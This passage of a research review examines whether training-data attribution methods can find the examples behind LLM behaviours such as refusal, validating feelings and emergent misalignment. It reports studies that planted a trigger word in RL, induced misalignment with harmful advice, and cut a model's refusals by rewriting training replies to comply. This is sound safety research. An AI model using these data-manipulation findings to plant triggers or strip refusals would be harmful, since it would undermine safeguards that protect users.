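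For most behaviours, none of the methods did significantly better than random deletion. The exception was refusal, for which the classifier and the judge worked best. The result for validating feelings is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet deleting fifty times as many examples did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often.

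After Rosser and Lee removed the examples that the classifier had picked for ethical frameworks, the model cited such frameworks much less. But it also scored like the model before fine-tuning on all six other behaviours tested, so the fine-tuning itself had apparently gone wrong. Without those six tests, the attribution would have looked successful.

Rosser and Lee ran a positive control, a test where they knew the answer, to check that their methods could work. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Only the advice caused emergent misalignment. They then used each method to delete 6,000 examples.

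| Method | Share of the bad advice deleted | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC deleted slightly more of the bad advice than the activation-shift method but left twice as much misalignment. Jiao and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in DATE-LM. With roughly 800 replies per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random deletion is only about one standard error.

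This control was also much easier than the main experiment, because half the data came from a single bad source and a reader could recognise the advice as risky. The control shows that the judge and the classifier can find a concentrated, visible cause, but not that they can find a faint one.

### Why might deletion change nothing?

At least five things could explain the failures, and Rosser and Lee's other experiments bear on some of them more than others.

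**The probes may have specified the wrong behaviour.** The judge and the classifier depended on the same rubric. The judge's instructions were also a problem, because they said to ignore each document's topic and look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance, even when the behaviour was validating feelings. Its list might therefore contain deferential replies of every kind. None of the controls rules this out, but the trait-by-method table could. If the judge's rankings for validating feelings and for presenting both sides were nearly the same, the judge would probably be detecting something more general than either behaviour.

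**The estimator may be poor.** The positive control gives little reason to trust EK-FAC's failures in the main experiment, but the judge and the classifier passed the control and still also failed on most of the seven behaviours. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a more general test, which is to train many models on random subsets of the data and check whether the attribution scores predict their outputs. If they do, and deleting the top documents still leaves the behaviour unchanged, the estimator is probably not the problem.

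**The behaviour may be spread across the data.** Rosser and Lee trained the model on only coding problems and, separately, on only reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal answers and the habit of presenting both sides. If a model can learn a habit from almost any part of the data, deleting a tenth of the data leaves plenty of examples that teach it. Bold formatting and validating feelings were less prominent after this narrow training, and refusal did not increase. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data, refusal returned. The deletion and addition results therefore both indicate that those examples teach refusal.

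**The model may have had the behaviour before fine-tuning.** Narrow training also fits this explanation, since coding problems might bring out habits the model learned earlier. To test it, Rosser and Lee took replies from the official OLMo 3 assistant, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. That model showed most of the behaviours, but refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new. They also repeated the deletions for two behaviours starting from a model without mid-training, and these worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

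**The evaluation may mostly measure whether the model acts as an assistant.** Before fine-tuning, only 14.5% of the model's replies counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 49% afterwards. A model that doesn't stick to the question will rarely present both sides of it. Rosser and Lee therefore compared only usable answers, and separately started the model's reasoning with "Okay", which helped it stay on task. Both changes shrank the apparent effect of fine-tuning, and for some behaviours they removed it. A clear difference remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings.

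The fine-tuning data may therefore have contained little for an attribution to find for the generic behaviours. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because the model seems to have learned it during fine-tuning and deletion still failed. The probe examples may have specified the wrong behaviour, or the cause may be spread across many training examples.

One reader of the post objected that its title was mildly misleading, and someone agreed in a reply that the work does not cover pretraining. Filtering can work at that stage, as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering pretraining data sharply reduced a model's knowledge of hazardous biology with little effect on its general knowledge. Another reader pointed out that OLMo's mid-training data already resembles its fine-tuning data, which is why Rosser and Lee had repeated some experiments without mid-training.

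A third commenter questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that removing the bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. In a quick replication done with an AI model, the commenter found that removing bold from the right data did reduce it. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of the original model's answers, compared with 29% in the post, possibly because the questions or prompt format differed. The commenter warned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

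### Replacing replies instead of deleting them

A deletion test can miss documents that contribute to a behaviour, because the remaining documents may still produce it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) demonstrates this with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, with replies either from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from the models that originally answered the prompts. The model trained on Gemini's replies often doubted that the year was 2026, while the one trained on the original replies mostly did not.

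In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to those prompts with the original ones removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The original replies could have merely taught the model the right date, so the reverse experiment matters too. Using Gemini's replies for only those prompts, and the original replies for the rest, was enough to produce the confusion.

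*From Reweighting to Rewriting* found a similar contrast. It used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, then deleted, repeated or rewrote those examples. The main behaviour was abstention, in which a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. Across four models, deleting or repeating the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting their replies changed the behaviour in the intended direction. The change was largest for the two kinds of unanswerable question that the probes represented, whereas rewriting random examples affected other kinds more evenly.

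The same study tested refusal in OLMo 2. On HarmBench, where a higher score means safer replies, the model scored 0.841 before any changes. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score only to 0.825. Rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631. Rewriting examples to refuse more often made the model do much worse on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a test of harmful requests alone would have missed this side effect.

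These deletions had little effect on refusal, whereas Rosser and Lee's reduced it. The two studies used different models, and Rosser and Lee deleted a share of the data at least four times as large. Their best methods for refusal were also not influence functions.

Rewriting training conversations is a limited check on attribution. If the investigator rewrites 2,000 conversations so that the agents are kind, and the chatbot becomes kinder, she has learned that rewriting those conversations is a good way to teach kindness, but the original versions may not have taught the chatbot contempt.

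### Adding documents linked to a persona

Developers seldom retrain a large model from scratch just to test an attribution, so researchers sometimes train a finished model further on the suspected documents instead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared versions trained on harmful and on sound advice, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler features. Training on harmful advice strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and requests to bypass a model's restrictions. Steering Gemma 3 27B along one such feature made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice.

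To find text behind these features, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each one. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control and cynical political blogs. When the researchers then trained each model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

The attribution succeeded by that measure, which was based on the same feature that had selected the documents. But it failed a test of behaviour, because the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers had cleaned them up and added matching prompts. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent replies 32% of the time.

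The result changed when a language model wrote new prompts and replies inspired by the documents. Training Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs made up to 10.4% of its replies misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. With pairs based on random documents, 4.0% of replies were misaligned at the same training settings. Both the content of the documents and the form of the training examples therefore mattered, but the experiment can't show whether the important difference in form was the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing.

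It also cannot show where the four models first acquired the features. Their pretraining data are not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a similar collection. They also lacked the computing power to remove such documents from pretraining.

### A planted cause in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own replies. It generates several replies to a prompt, called rollouts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, released BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for checking attributions in this setting, and tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The planted behaviour was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on examples of this pair, the model received extra reward for some of the early rollouts that contained "QZXBT".

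Nautiyal had confirmed the cause in a closely matched earlier experiment. Removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. Nautiyal then tested whether the attribution methods could find the rewarded rollouts. The table compares ranking rollouts by the similarity of their gradients to the behaviour's gradient with a control that ranks them only by gradient size.

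| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of selected rollouts that had the bonus** | | | |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| **Telling apart replies to the same prompt (chance = 0.5)** | | | |
| Gradient similarity | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

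Gradient similarity found the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the chance rate, but gradient size, which uses no probe, did about as well. In this kind of training, a group of replies that all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, so the steps that contained it had large gradients. Both methods had found the steps where the model was learning something, rather than the replies that taught it "QZXBT".

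The lower half of the table comes from a finer test, in which Nautiyal calculated a separate gradient for each reply. By then the model usually answered with "QZXBT", so it assigned the highest probability to replies with that word. A simple measure of that probability predicted whether a reply contained "QZXBT" at least as well as the gradient methods did. After Nautiyal corrected for this probability, the better method changed from run to run. In run 2, gradient similarity's score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, close to chance, on new replies from the same model. An investigator with only one run and one sample of replies could have concluded that either method was better.

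The choice of probe still made a consistent difference. Nautiyal built an artificial probe by placing "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, and a natural one from places where the word occurred in the model's own replies. The gradient of the word itself had a positive cosine similarity with the natural probe in all three runs, ranging from 0.11 to 0.30. Its similarity with the artificial probe ranged from −0.11 to 0.00, so in one run that probe pointed clearly the wrong way.

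A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the relevant rollouts, so the experiment reveals faults in attribution methods but doesn't show that they add anything useful. Contempt has no such marker to search for, and it is spread over a whole reply. Nautiyal leaves open whether scoring individual words would work for a behaviour like that.
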